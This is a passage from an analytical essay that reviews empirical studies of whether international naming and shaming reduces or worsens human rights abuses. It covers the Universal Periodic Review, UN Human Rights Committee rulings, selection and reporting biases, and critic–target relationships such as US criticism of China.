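The best evidence on how governments react to scrutiny comes from the Universal Periodic Review, because the Human Rights Council drew lots in September 2007 to decide when each state would be reviewed. *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025) compares states in the year of their review with other states from 2008 to 2020. Because the draw largely determined the dates, a government's conduct should not have affected when it was reviewed. This removes most of the selection problem in DeMeritt and Conrad's study.

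Governments did more of what reviewers ask for in years when they were under review. They granted amnesties to political opponents in 4.44 percent of those years, compared with 2.43 percent of other years. The chance that a state would start prosecuting its own officials for human rights abuses rose from 13.5 to 18.2 percent. During its review in October 2013, Israel's delegation announced that a group of Palestinian prisoners would go free that night.

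Truth commissions, by contrast, were less common in review years. Governments created them in 1.55 percent of ordinary years but only 0.21 percent of review years. That amounts to one commission, when the ordinary rate would have produced about seven. This is a little surprising, because a commission with no real powers might seem an ideal way to gain credit without consequences. Schmidt's explanation is that a truth commission may uncover new evidence of abuse while others are examining the government's record. Governments also had little credit to gain, since only six comments in the first two rounds of reviews mentioned a truth commission, while words beginning with "prosecut" appeared 1,373 times.

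The finding about truth commissions is less secure than the one about amnesties. A rule about Council terms set the review year for the fifty-six states that were members or about to join. When Schmidt held those dates fixed in a stricter check, the result for amnesties survived, but the results for commissions and trials were sensitive to this assumption. A government might also have only postponed a commission until after its review. Schmidt found no sign of a rebound in later years, but there were so few commissions that a small rebound would be easy to miss.

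Schmidt found no change in torture, political killings or overall respect for human rights. His explanation is that leaders can free a prisoner or open a trial quickly but can't quickly control every policeman, and that some abuse comes from poor training or overloaded courts. The amnesty and truth commission effects were strongest where courts put few limits on the executive, which is also where there is most reason to suspect window-dressing. Schmidt leaves open whether governments are gaming the review or making lasting reforms, though prisoners who are released benefit either way.

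Neither torture nor killing rose in these results, which counts against the view that scrutiny generally shifts abuse from one form to another. But the Universal Periodic Review is mild and covers every government in turn. A government may see less need to hide torture from a three-and-a-half-hour discussion in Geneva than from a campaign aimed at it alone.

### Cutting off the information

A government can make all of its abuses less visible at once by silencing the local groups that document them. In *Silencing Their Critics*, Smidt, Perera and colleagues (2020) counted eleven kinds of restriction on such groups, including limits on travel and funding, surveillance, arrest and killing. They also looked at how many Urgent Actions (public appeals about specific violations) Amnesty issued on 159 countries between 1998 and 2007.

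Mild restrictions seem to backfire on the government. Going from no kinds of restriction to six added at least 2.8 Amnesty appeals a year, compared with an average of 1.9. Going from six kinds to ten removed at least 1.5. A group that has lost its foreign funding can still contact Amnesty and has a new grievance to report, but this is harder for a group whose staff are in prison and whose bank account is frozen. The evidence for the decline is stronger than for the rise, because only the decline was statistically significant when Smidt and colleagues used Reuters reports in place of Amnesty's appeals.

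Egypt is their example of how this works. The Egyptian Organization for Human Rights campaigned against torture during the 1990s and passed information to partners abroad. In 1998 the authorities detained its secretary general, Hafez Abu Seada, after the group published another report on torture. They then froze its assets and accused it of joining a foreign effort to discredit the country, and a 1999 law required all such groups to get permission to receive foreign money. The organisation cut staff and closed provincial offices. It issued 17 press statements in 1999, including nine about grave abuses. In 2000 it issued six, none of them about torture or other grave abuses.

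Amnesty soon had less information about torture in Egypt. It had issued dozens of appeals on the country in 1998 and early 1999, five of them with specific details of torture. In 2000 and 2001 it issued seven appeals about torture, and only one contained testimony from victims. In the other six, Amnesty could only warn that torture might happen.

Smidt and colleagues draw a lesson for researchers as well as campaigners, because the scores that measure repression depend on what people manage to report. A government that closes enough of the organisations that report abuses may appear to improve. A study of shaming would then count the apparent improvement as a success for the critics, even though they had failed.

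### Has the abuse changed, or only the reporting?

A government can also appear to have switched abuses when it hasn't, if closer scrutiny after a condemnation of killings uncovers torture that was already happening. DeMeritt and Conrad acknowledge that their data measure reports of abuse, not abuse itself. They hope that adjusting for changes over time removes some of the error, but this can do little about the extra attention that follows criticism of one country.

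Evidence that doesn't depend on current monitors would help, such as prison registers, burial records or archives that open after a government falls. If disappearances really replaced killings, the records should show that they began after the criticism and affected the same kinds of people as the killings had. If only the reporting changed, the records should show that disappearances were already happening before the criticism.

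Researchers can also measure monitoring directly. *Patterns of Civilian Victimization in Response to International Human Rights Condemnation*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, does this for Myanmar, using data on condemnation, attacks on civilians and how intensively NGOs monitor each region. If the recorded mix of abuses changed after condemnation even where monitoring stayed the same, better reporting would be unlikely to explain the change. Measuring monitoring would not solve the problem that armed groups may choose to operate where nobody is watching.

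### Can a partial switch still be a gain?

Substitution doesn't prove that criticism has failed, though it is often presented as proof. In the invented example, 100 killings became 70 disappearances. Even if all 70 people were secretly killed, the criticism saved 30 lives. But 70 families don't know what happened to their relatives and may spend decades trying to find out. Someone who thought a disappearance was one and a half times as bad as an open killing would put the new harm at 105, compared with the original 100, and would have to call the result backlash.

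Real cases are harder to judge because the numbers are missing. Abouharb is right to warn that a fall in killings may only be a change of strategy, but a government that switches methods for half of its victims and spares the rest still does less harm than before, unless the new method is at least twice as bad. CIRI scores can't settle whether total harm has fallen, because a one-step worsening in a country's torture score may mean ten more victims or several thousand, and the scores don't show how large a drop in killings would offset that.

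## The case that criticism restrains governments

Several large studies have found less abuse after criticism, though usually only under certain conditions. Researchers who defend shaming also argue that studies with discouraging results can mislead, because critics pay most attention to governments already in trouble, and bad years will tend to follow criticism whether or not it does any harm.

### Criticism that others join

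In a 2012 study they summarise for OpenGlobalRights, Amanda Murdie and David Davis used Reuters reports to record how international human rights organisations dealt with governments. For instance, when Human Rights Watch demanded action from the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001, they recorded it as one demand. Their data covered about 1,300 country-years, from roughly 130 states between 1992 and 2004.

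Criticism from these organisations made no difference by itself. Respect for physical integrity rights improved when the country also had many human rights groups working inside it, or when other states, international bodies or foreign individuals also put pressure on the government. It improved most when both were true. Outside pressure mattered more than the presence of local groups and seemed to work even where no rights organisation was present, which is encouraging for people campaigning about countries whose governments have closed local groups down.

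Foreign governments choose which campaigns to join, though, and may wait until the target government looks ready to give way. In that case, the improvement might have come without them. They can also cut aid or hold up a trade deal, so the target government may have changed its mind mainly because of the money, not the embarrassment.

### Killings

In *International Organizations and Government Killing*, DeMeritt (2012) found that criticism by human rights groups and the UN made governments less likely to kill civilians and made the killing less severe when it did happen. Criticism was better at preventing killing than at limiting the number of deaths once killing had begun. DeMeritt reasons that a leader who wants people killed has to get someone else to do it, which gives critics more than one way to discourage killing.

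Matthew Krain's *J'Accuse! Does Naming and Shaming Perpetrators Reduce the Severity of Genocides* (2012) examines genocides and political mass murders already in progress and finds that criticism made them less severe. It is hard to be sure of this because mass killing often declines after a peak. If critics are loudest at the peak, the killing will usually be lower afterwards even if criticism has no effect.

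Killings would also fall if governments had switched to disappearances. DeMeritt's earlier result is therefore compatible with her later one, and neither she nor Krain can rule out such a switch by looking at killings alone.

### Dictatorships and democracies

In *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?*, Hendrix and Wong (2012) used Western press reports and Amnesty's appeals to study the effects of criticism. They found improvement after criticism in autocracies, but either no effect or a worsening in democracies and in hybrid regimes, which combine democratic and authoritarian features. One might expect democracies to respond best, since their leaders have voters to worry about.

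Their explanation is that people learn little from a foreign report where opposition parties and a fairly free press already report abuses, while a dictator who has silenced both has more to lose from such a report. They found much the same for civil liberties, which improved in autocracies after Amnesty's Urgent Actions (p < 0.01) but tended to be worse after them elsewhere.

If they are right, a worldwide average mixes a benefit in some countries with a harm in others, and the small overall effects that Hafner-Burton found could hide both. But defenders of shaming can't easily rely on this result, because it includes backlash in some of the countries where campaigners find it easiest to work. It also fits poorly with the finding that criticism works better where there are many local rights groups, since those groups are usually freest in democracies. One guess is that foreign pressure accounts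 for most of the effect in dictatorships, while local groups matter more elsewhere.

### Rulings by the UN Human Rights Committee

The Human Rights Committee is a panel of independent experts that oversees the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights. People can complain to the Committee that a government violated their rights, if that government has agreed to the procedure. The Committee's rulings are public but not binding.

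Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, collected 984 of these complaints against repressive governments. Of the 463 that concerned physical integrity violations, the Committee upheld 398 and rejected 14 on their merits. Most of the others were inadmissible. She then compared how 56 countries treated their citizens in years with and without such rulings, up to 2016.

Rulings are useful for this purpose because they come late. The Committee publishes its decision on average about four years after the complaint, and the delay varies so much that a government can't easily predict the date. By then most other criticism of the abuse has died down. Schoner found that respect for physical integrity rights rose in the year of a ruling and did not fall afterwards. It had not been rising in the years before, and it did not rise when people filed complaints.

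The effect is small. According to the *Online Appendix and Supplemental Information* to the published version, each ruling raised respect by 0.024 on a scale from −2.82 to 2.76 in the data. No country had more than eight of these rulings in one year, so they would add at most 0.19 in a year. In the same model, war is associated with a fall of 0.229.

Nearly all of the effect came from rulings in which a lawyer or an organisation had represented the victim. Those had an estimated effect of 0.039, compared with 0.005 for the rest. Schoner attributes this to organisations publicising the rulings they win. They might also prefer to bring cases against governments that they expect to listen. In her dissertation, *Repressive Regimes and Individual Petitions in the Human Rights Committee*, Schoner (2022) adds that rulings are more damaging to a government when its economy depends on the European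 Union, which again suggests that money explains part of the effect.

The result becomes much weaker when Schoner also controls for other kinds of shaming:

| Additional control | Country-years | Effect of each ruling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 994 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Criticism by the UN's main human rights body | 548 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Criticism by campaign groups | 500 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
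| Amnesty's reports | 738 | −0.005 | 0.019 |
| US State Department reports | 771 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

Only the first estimate is statistically significant, which usually requires an estimate to be about twice its standard error. Schoner points out that the data on other shaming cover fewer years, which makes any small effect harder to detect. That would explain the larger standard errors, but not by itself why three of the four estimates are close to zero. The other shaming probably doesn't explain this either, because she finds almost no correlation between it and the rulings. The most likely reason is that the main result depends heavily on the country-years that drop out.

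Algeria shows that a ruling may achieve little for the person who sought it. Nassera Dutour, whose association the authorities closed in March 2026, told Schoner in 2021 that the rulings annoyed the government because "they are very aware of their image". But according to an Al Jazeera report from that year, which Schoner quotes, the government had implemented none of the 44 decisions on Algerian cases. If the rulings did restrain the government, they did so by some means other than compliance.

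### Do critics choose governments that are getting worse?

The most important objection to the backlash findings is the selection effect, and an example shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose 100 governments all score 4 on a repression scale from 0 to 8, where higher is worse. Twenty are about to rise to 6, perhaps because an election is coming and the ruler expects to lose. The other 80 will stay at 4. Critics hear about the coming trouble from local contacts, so they name 16 of the 20 and 4 of the 80. Suppose also that criticism lowers every named government's score by 0.5.

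The next year's scores look like this:

| | Named by critics | Not named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to get worse | 5.5 (16 governments) | 6.0 (4 governments) | −0.5 |
| Stable | 3.5 (4 governments) | 4.0 (76 governments) | −0.5 |
| All | 5.1 (20 governments) | 4.1 (80 governments) | +1.0 |

Repression rose by an average of 1.1 points among the named governments and 0.1 among the rest. A researcher who saw just the bottom row would conclude that criticism raises repression by one point, when it actually lowers it by half a point. Adjusting for the previous year's repression wouldn't help, because every government started at 4. The researcher would need to know, as the critics did, which governments were about to get worse.

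Critics don't have to be very good at spotting trouble for this to happen. If they had named 20 governments at random, about 4 would have been about to get worse. If 8 of the 20 were about to get worse, the overall comparison would show no benefit from criticism, and if more than 8 were, criticism would look harmful.

Hafner-Burton's estimate for terror is so small (about a tenth of a point between the least and the most criticised countries) that mild selection could have produced it. But the example shows only that selection could make a benefit look like a harm, not that it did. Selection can also work the other way. Campaigners have limited staff and like to win, so they may pick governments that already seem likely to give in. Criticism would then get credit for improvements that were coming anyway, which is a reason to be wary of the positive studies too.

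### Stricter reporting

Defenders also point out that closer scrutiny can worsen a country's repression score even when repression has not increased. Suppose police torture 200 people in each of two years, but monitors document 20 cases in the first year and 80 in the second because a shaming campaign has brought in investigators. The score would probably get worse, and the campaign would appear to have backfired.

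Monitoring also varies between countries. Park argues in *The Politics of Naming and Shaming* that campaign groups get more information where civil society is strong, so they report too much about countries with good records and too little about those with bad ones.

Monitors also look harder today than they did in the 1970s and object to more of what they find, so the same conduct may earn a worse score now. Schoner therefore uses a measure developed by the political scientists Christopher Fariss and Keith Schnakenberg. It estimates a government's true conduct, which nobody observes directly, from many sources and adjusts for the annual reports having become stricter.

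Schoner's result depends on this choice of measure. With the Political Terror Scale, which comes from annual human rights reports and makes no allowance for stricter reporting, the effect of a ruling is positive but not statistically significant (0.031, with a standard error of 0.021). With an updated version of the CIRI scores, it is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Stricter reporting could be masking a real improvement in the older scores, but Schoner's models already adjust for a steady trend over time, so there is reason to doubt a finding that appears on only one measure out of three.

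The adjusted measure also doesn't solve the problem in the torture example. It corrects for a worldwide change in standards, which affects criticised and uncriticised governments alike, but not for an influx of investigators into one country because of a campaign. Such an influx would create a false impression of backlash.

### Abuses that never happen

Criticism might do most of its good by deterring abuses before they happen. A government may decide against a massacre because it expects condemnation. There would then be no massacre to condemn, and nobody would count one as prevented.

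OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* gives the example of Mexico in 1994, when the army had surrounded the Zapatistas, a small guerrilla group fighting for the political inclusion of indigenous people. The government had a long history of repressing organised dissent, but with journalists and campaigners around the world watching, it chose to negotiate. It also had other reasons for restraint. The North American Free Trade Agreement had come into force on the day the rebellion began, and a massacre would have looked bad to investors.

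If deterrence works like this, studies of shamed governments leave out the ones that the threat of shaming restrained. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 governments are tempted to crush a protest movement. Thirty hold back because they expect monitors to report it. The other 20 decide they can live with the criticism and go ahead, and none of them stops when it arrives. A study of those 20 would find that shaming achieved nothing, even though the threat of it had protected people in 30 countries.

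The article tests this idea by measuring monitoring, meaning how much human rights information is available about a country and how many people and organisations produce it. Between 1976 and 2017, monitoring reduced the chance of new abuses by 30 percent in many countries. About 85 percent of countries showed statistically significant improvement as monitoring increased. Actual shaming had no effect, as expected if governments that commit abuses have already taken the likely shaming into account.

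Torture that leaves scars and stealth torture, which leaves no marks, were both about 60 percent lower at the 95th percentile of monitoring than at the 5th. If governments were switching to stealth methods, stealth torture should have risen. More monitors should also uncover more torture, which makes the lower recorded levels more impressive.

But monitoring may be low because repression is high. A ruler planning a crackdown has a strong reason to silence local monitors first, as Egypt's government did. Countries with little monitoring would then have more abuse even if monitoring deterred nobody. Comparing the 5th percentile with the 95th also means comparing some of the most closed countries in the world with some of the most open, which differ in much more than their number of monitors.

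### Do governments really swap one abuse for another?

Defenders also dispute the evidence for substitution. Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2021), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, ask whether promoting human rights creates new violations. They distinguish three ways it might: through backlash, through trade-offs (as when a government with limited resources neglects one right to attend to another), or through counteraction, their term for something close to tactical substitution. The article concentrates on counteraction.

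Most studies of counteraction show that after international pressure, the targeted abuse went down and some other abuse went up. Strezhnev and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to show that governments replaced one with the other. If criticism leads ten governments to stop killing opponents and provokes ten others into making people disappear, the averages will show fewer killings and more disappearances, although no government has swapped one for the other. Better reporting could produce the same pattern.

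To show counteraction, a researcher has to show that the fall in killings caused the rise in disappearances. The correlations of criticism with fewer killings and more disappearances can show this only if criticism affects disappearances solely through killings, in which case it serves as an instrumental variable for killings. This is a strong assumption, because criticism can anger a ruler, encourage the opposition and attract reporters at the same time. Strezhnev and colleagues propose ways to test how far a result depends on the assumption. They re-examined two prominent findings of counteraction and judged the evidence weak in both.

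Governments may still sometimes switch from one abuse to another, and DiBlasi's militias or Rejali's stealth torture may be examples. But this argument does mean that DeMeritt and Conrad's correlations don't prove such a switch. It is also a weaker defense of criticism than it may seem. If criticism provoked those ten governments into making people disappear, it did harm, whether the cause was backlash or counteraction.

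### What the other side can answer

Critics plausibly focus on countries that are getting worse, but this selection is a less convincing explanation for the trouble that Steinert and Smidt found particular Indian organisations had after UN letters mentioned them. A group that sees trouble coming may appeal to the UN because of it, in which case the police would have arrived without the letter. But that can't explain cases in which a government gives the complaint as its reason, as Algeria did when it banned its League for the Defence of Human Rights.

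Stricter reporting doesn't explain these cases either. An arrest at the airport on the way to a UN meeting is a fairly definite event, and monitors would have reported it in 1990 as readily as today.

The deterrence argument has a different weakness, which is that it can explain almost any result. If a government behaves well and nobody criticises it, supporters of the argument can say the threat of criticism worked. If it behaves badly and ignores its critics, they can say the threat had already prevented what abuse it could. Even a rise in abuse after criticism would fit, because the governments that commit abuses despite the threat are the ones that care least about foreign opinion. The argument needs a prediction that could fail, and the clearest one is that new abuses should increase when monitors leave.

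Deterrence and backlash can also both occur. Of 50 governments, the threat of exposure might stop 30 from shooting protesters, while actual exposure leads the other 20 to jail whoever supplied the evidence. Someone deciding whether to support human rights monitoring in general would care most about the governments it deters, but a campaigner about to publish a witness's name should be thinking about the ones that retaliate.

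### What would settle it

A decisive study would need criticism that arrives for reasons unrelated to what the government is about to do. Comparing whole countries probably won't be enough, because the effects seem so small. On a rough calculation from Schoner's figures, an experiment that gave half its countries one extra ruling a year would need about 1,700 country-years in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.024. Together, the two halves would require nearly 18 years of data on every UN member.

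Individual cases look more promising. Amnesty hears of more prisoners than it can campaign for, so it could list equally urgent cases whose families had agreed to publicity, and choose among them by lot. Researchers would then record releases, deaths and transfers in the same way for everyone on the list, including those not chosen. They would also have to follow the relatives and lawyers who supplied the information, to detect reprisals, and other prisoners in the same jails, in case the guards mistreated them instead.

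That would still not test deterrence, because every person on the list would already be in prison. To test it, researchers would need monitoring to change for reasons unrelated to the country concerned, such as a foreign donor closing a grant programme because of its own budget. If the threat of exposure restrains governments, new abuses should rise in the countries that lose their monitors, though somebody else would have to be there to count them.

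## The case that the effect depends on who criticises

Most of the studies so far count how much criticism a government received, or sort it by type of critic. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argues that the quality of the target's relationship with the critic matters more.

### What a partner can take away

Governments rely on their partners for weapons, aid and votes at the UN. A partner that objects to torture doesn't need to make threats, because the target can see that the partnership may suffer. The target also has reason to think the objection is sincere, since the partner takes a risk by making it. A rival has much less to withdraw, and its target can tell citizens, often plausibly, that the rival only wants to make the country look bad.

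A leader can even benefit from refusing a rival's demands. People tend to resent foreigners telling them what to do, so refusing makes the leader look stronger than conceding would. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman compares this to a Trump supporter who gets thrown out of a restaurant for wearing a campaign hat and then boasts about it to other Trump supporters.

A rival's criticism can fail without causing backlash, as an invented example shows. Suppose keeping a dissident in prison is worth 10 units to a government. An ally protests, and the government sees a one in ten chance that it will lose cooperation worth 200 units if it refuses to free him. The expected loss from refusing is 20 units, so it frees him. If a rival protests instead, the government has no cooperation to lose, and the dissident stays in prison, as he would have without the protest.

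Suppose a second government was about to release the prisoner because holding him does it 3 units of harm. A rival's protest makes releasing him look like surrender, which would lose the government 5 units of support at home. Keeping him now does the government less harm than releasing him, so it keeps him, which is backlash. On this reasoning, a rival's criticism is most dangerous when a government is close to doing what the rival wants.

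The two main cases in the book fit the theory only loosely. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the United States hesitated to criticise Saudi Arabia, which threatened to retaliate economically. Terman credits what US criticism there was with the release of some Saudi dissidents. She thinks wider reforms would have followed if the Biden administration had kept up the pressure instead of recognising the crown prince's immunity, but that is hard to know. The Saudi threat also shows that a partnership gives the target leverage over the critic.

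Her other case is Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, an Iranian woman sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. North American and European governments loudly condemned the sentence. Iranian officials called the criticism propaganda, pointed out that the United States also has the death penalty, and defended the stoning law as part of their religious identity. Terman concludes that foreign shaming led them to defend the law. But Iran never stoned Ashtiani, so the case is much stronger evidence of defiant speech than of worse conduct.

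### How governments answer their friends at the UN

Governments in the Universal Periodic Review have to say publicly which recommendations they accept. In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) used these responses to compare how governments answered friends and rivals who asked for similar things. They sorted 41,066 recommendations from the first twenty sessions into three levels of severity. Governments accepted 96 percent of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for something trivial such as sharing best practices. They accepted 84 percent of those asking for action in general terms and 56 percent of those demanding a change in behaviour.

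Terman and Voeten measured friendship in four ways: how similarly the critic and the target voted in the UN General Assembly, whether they had a formal military alliance, whether the critic sold arms to the target, and what share of the target's foreign aid came from the critic. The table shows how many percentage points each tie added to or subtracted from the chance that the target would accept a recommendation, in a model that included all four.

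| Tie between critic and target | All recommendations | Most severe only |
|---|---|---|
| UN voting closer by one standard deviation | +6 | +8 |
| Critic sells arms to target | +5 | +6 |
| Formal alliance | +1 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) |
| Critic provides all of target's aid, rather than none | +9 | +5 (not significant) |

The model compares recommendations on the same broad issue and at the same level of severity. It also adjusts for the permanent characteristics of every critic and target, so the results don't simply reflect that some countries are more persuasive or more stubborn than others.

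The pattern supports the idea that governments accept criticism more readily from friends, but it is less clear that they do so for fear of losing the friendship. Similar voting at the UN is the most consistent predictor, and it measures a shared outlook more than dependence. A government may accept a like-minded country's advice because it agrees with the advice. Aid should be a better test of dependence, but its effect is not significant for the most severe recommendations, or for recommendations in general when the model leaves out the other ties. The result for arms sales is the best evidence for Terman's explanation, since a government that needs spare parts for its fighter jets has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with its supplier.

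Friendly states also criticised more gently. A critic whose voting was one standard deviation closer to the target's made recommendations 0.13 points milder on the three-point scale. When the UN reviewed Tunisia in 2008, less than three years before Tunisians overthrew their dictator, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy. France, the former colonial power and another donor, avoided the subjects of torture and free expression.

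Terman told UChicago News that shaming is most common where it is least likely to help, because partners hold back from criticising. This dilemma is central to her theory.

The UN data support a weaker version of that claim. Friendly states were more likely than others to take part in a review, so a government hears a good deal from them, though less of it is harsh. Partners do sometimes criticise severely. Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 recommendations of the most severe kind from military allies, about 9 percent of the severe recommendations in their models, and 339 from arms suppliers.

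### Did the friends ask for less?

Governments may accept more recommendations from their friends because their friends ask for easier things. Terman and Voeten adjust for this, but their categories are broad. One country might ask for better training of judges and another for the release of an opposition leader. Both could count as severe recommendations about justice, although only the second threatens the government.

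Evidence from the same UN reviews suggests that this problem is real. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, Terman and Byun (2021) find that states tend to confront adversaries about sensitive matters, meaning those that undermine a regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with friends. If states also do this within Terman and Voeten's eight broad issue categories, part of the six-point advantage is due to what was requested rather than who requested it.

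The topic of a recommendation does matter. Among the most severe recommendations, governments were 16 points more likely to accept those about women, children and trafficking, 5 points less likely to accept those about physical integrity (which includes the death penalty), and 12 to 14 points less likely to accept those about migration. Physical integrity fits Terman and Byun's account, since a ruler may depend on torture and political imprisonment to stay in power. Migration fits less well, because few governments would fall if they treated refugees better, though many might lose votes.

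Friendly states may also have arranged their recommendations with the government in advance. Other states share 140 minutes of speaking time in a review, and each gets about three minutes at most. The government under review therefore has a reason to fill the list with friendly speakers, who can expect the same favour at their own reviews. A friendly state might then recommend a reform that the government has already drafted. Acceptance rates would be high even though these recommendations put no pressure on the government.

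One could test this with recommendations from countries that buy arms from the government under review. These should be accepted more often if friends are just doing each other favours, but not if suppliers succeed because they have leverage. Terman and Voeten predict that only the supplier has influence, but their main models of acceptance include arms sales in one direction only, so they don't test this prediction.

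Sergio Vieira de Mello, a former UN human rights chief, told delegates who complained about politics that they were "like fish criticizing one another for being wet". Terman and Voeten similarly think the UN's Universal Periodic Review matters because governments learn from it which abuses could damage which partnerships, something they could not learn from an impartial panel.

### From accepting to complying

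Accepting a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out. Terman and Voeten say their results can't show how the reviews affect human rights, though they regard acceptance as a meaningful sign. They cite UPR Info, the non-profit that collected their data, which calculated that two and a half years after a review, governments had at least partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 percent of the others.

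Suppose that accepting a recommendation causes that whole difference. This is generous, because governments presumably accept what they already mean to do. A critic one standard deviation friendlier would get 6 more acceptances for every 100 recommendations, and so

*6 × (0.48 − 0.19) ≈ 1.7*

more recommendations carried out, some of them only in part. That is still worth having, if one of them frees a prisoner, but it is a small return for a large difference in friendship.

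The same data are weak evidence of backlash, because a government that rejects a rival's recommendation may carry on as it would have without it. Outright rejection is also less common than one might expect. Governments accepted 56 percent of severe recommendations overall, and could be expected to accept roughly 40 percent of those from a critic whose voting was two standard deviations further than average from their own. Evidence that a rival's criticism makes things worse has to come from what happens inside the target country.

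### What the People's Daily chose to print

The Chinese government controls its newspapers closely enough to keep most foreign criticism from most readers. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, asks why it often doesn't. In January 2012 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, reported in some detail what Human Rights Watch had written about forced relocation in Tibet, forced confessions and torture, though few of its readers would otherwise have heard of the report.

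He collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011, all from English-language sources, and found that the *People's Daily* had reported 228 of them, or 17 percent. American pressure was up to 118 percent more likely to appear than pressure from other Western sources. Pressure from non-Western countries was less than a tenth as likely to appear as American pressure.

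The newspaper's preference for American critics remained after Gruffydd-Jones adjusted for *New York Times* coverage, a sign of a story's size. Pressure that the *Times* had covered was almost twice as likely to appear in the newspaper. After the violence in the Chinese city of Urumqi in July 2009, Turkish ministers called the crackdown on Uyghurs genocide. Chinese state media left this out and attacked French and American news coverage.

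Coverage also depended on timing. In the 28 days after a geopolitical incident between China and the United States, the *People's Daily* published 419 percent more coverage of American pressure than in other periods, or just over five times as much. Its coverage of pressure from others did not increase. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the paper reported a resolution in the US Congress marking the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, a subject it otherwise rarely mentioned. Gruffydd-Jones reports that coverage of American pressure was 166 percent lower in the 28 days after official Chinese visits to the United States. Coverage can't fall by more than 100 percent, so he presumably means there was about 2.7 times as much at other times.

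His explanation is that the Party wants citizens to see human rights as a contest between nations. Readers may sympathise with a prisoner when they learn he was tortured, but want to defend China when they read that Washington is attacking it. The newspaper's selection of stories supports this explanation. It printed only 0.4 percent of the criticism that revealed specifics, such as the names of people tortured, and was much more likely to print general complaints and those about well-known policies, like the one-child policy.

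Gruffydd-Jones uses the death penalty to explain why a one-party state would care about public opinion. Chinese courts imposed the penalty far less often in 2013 than in 2002. One researcher he cites attributes the change to public anger over wrongful executions, such as that of Nie Shubin, whom the state executed for a killing that another man confessed to ten years later. If public anger can produce reforms, the government gains by directing it at foreigners.

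This is a problem for Hendrix and Wong's explanation of why criticism seems to work better in dictatorships. Their explanation depends on people learning from foreign reports what the local press leaves out, but a government that controls the press can also choose which foreign reports its people read. The Chinese government seems to have chosen the ones that helped it.

Gruffydd-Jones accepts that the newspaper's choices don't show its editors' motives. A propaganda department that wanted to discredit the United States after the Belgrade bombing might have used any American statement it could find, without considering what readers believed about human rights. He therefore tested whether American criticism makes Chinese people more content with their rights.

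### An experiment on Chinese citizens

In February 2016 Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 people in China online and divided them at random into three groups. One group read nothing, and the other two read a two-sentence news item in which a spokeswoman said, "The Chinese government must improve the rights of women in China." She spoke for the United States in one version and for the African Union, which is not a rival of China, in the other. He then asked everyone whether they agreed that women's rights in China were not good enough, and whether they would sign a petition for improvements.

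American criticism reduced people's grievances by about 6.6 percentage points compared with the group that read nothing (p = 0.02), and reduced their willingness to sign by about 7.7 points (p = 0.015). Criticism from the African Union had no effect on grievances. The reaction to the United States was stronger in people who were prouder of being Chinese, as one would expect if they felt their nation was under attack.

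The backlash against American criticism doesn't seem to have come from general dislike of the United States. People who liked the country reacted more strongly, if anything, and so did those who distrusted its policy towards China. Gruffydd-Jones also interviewed 100 people he approached in parks and other public places. Many thought the United States would only say such things to attack China. They were politer about the African Union, but often called it hypocritical because African countries had their own problems with gender equality. Since the African Union's criticism provoked no backlash, perceived hypocrisy alone probably doesn't explain the reaction to the United States.

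At the end of the survey, those who had read the criticism also read that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government, "rather than the Chinese people", for the problem. They then answered the question about women's rights again, and the backlash had vanished. The difference between the American group and the group that had read nothing was now 0.024 (p = 0.77), compared with −0.244 before.

This finding is the most useful one for people who write press releases, but also the least secure. Everyone who read the criticism also read the extra sentence saying that the people were not to blame, so there was no comparison group. Some of the annoyance may have worn off by the end of the survey, or people may have answered more carefully the second time. Assigning the sentence at random would be a better test. The original item had already addressed its demand to the Chinese government, so if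 the sentence did work, addressing the government was apparently not enough, and the critic also had to clear the people of blame explicitly.

Women's rights are also an unusually safe topic. Chinese rules prevented a survey on anything more sensitive, and Gruffydd-Jones did not want to put respondents at risk. The Party has long presented itself as the liberator of women, so people had counterarguments ready. Someone reading about a tortured lawyer might be too shocked to feel defensive. But the *People's Daily* hardly ever printed stories like that, and a vague American complaint on a permitted subject is quite close to what its readers saw.

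The experiment also leaves half of Terman's theory untested, because it included no criticism from a friend of China. Criticism from a rival did harm, while criticism from a neutral organisation, the African Union, had no effect. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that neutral states or organisations should lead the criticism and focus on specific abuses and individual leaders. His own results suggest that this would avoid a public backlash but might achieve little else with the public. Censors would also probably keep the specific abuses out of the newspapers.

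Officials may respond differently from the public. When China arrested a group of feminist activists in 2015, the arrests drew condemnation from around the world, and many Chinese activists asked the United States to join in. The authorities released the five women on bail after about a month, and Gruffydd-Jones thinks foreign pressure may well have helped. The same pressure could also have made millions of other people less interested in the women's cause.

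### Why governments keep criticising their rivals

Even if criticism from a rival rarely works, governments may criticise their rivals so often because their own voters like it. Bassan-Nygate (2025), in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, told 1,200 Americans about an imaginary country that violated human rights. Half also learned that the US government had condemned the country at the UN. The violations continued in both versions, so respondents could not credit the government with stopping them.

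The condemnation raised average approval of how the government had handled the matter from 3 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale. It also raised people's belief that the US government itself respected human rights from 3.7 to 5.4. These are very large effects for a survey experiment, but the respondents had little else to judge the government on. After a real condemnation, people would also have inflation and everything else in the news to consider.

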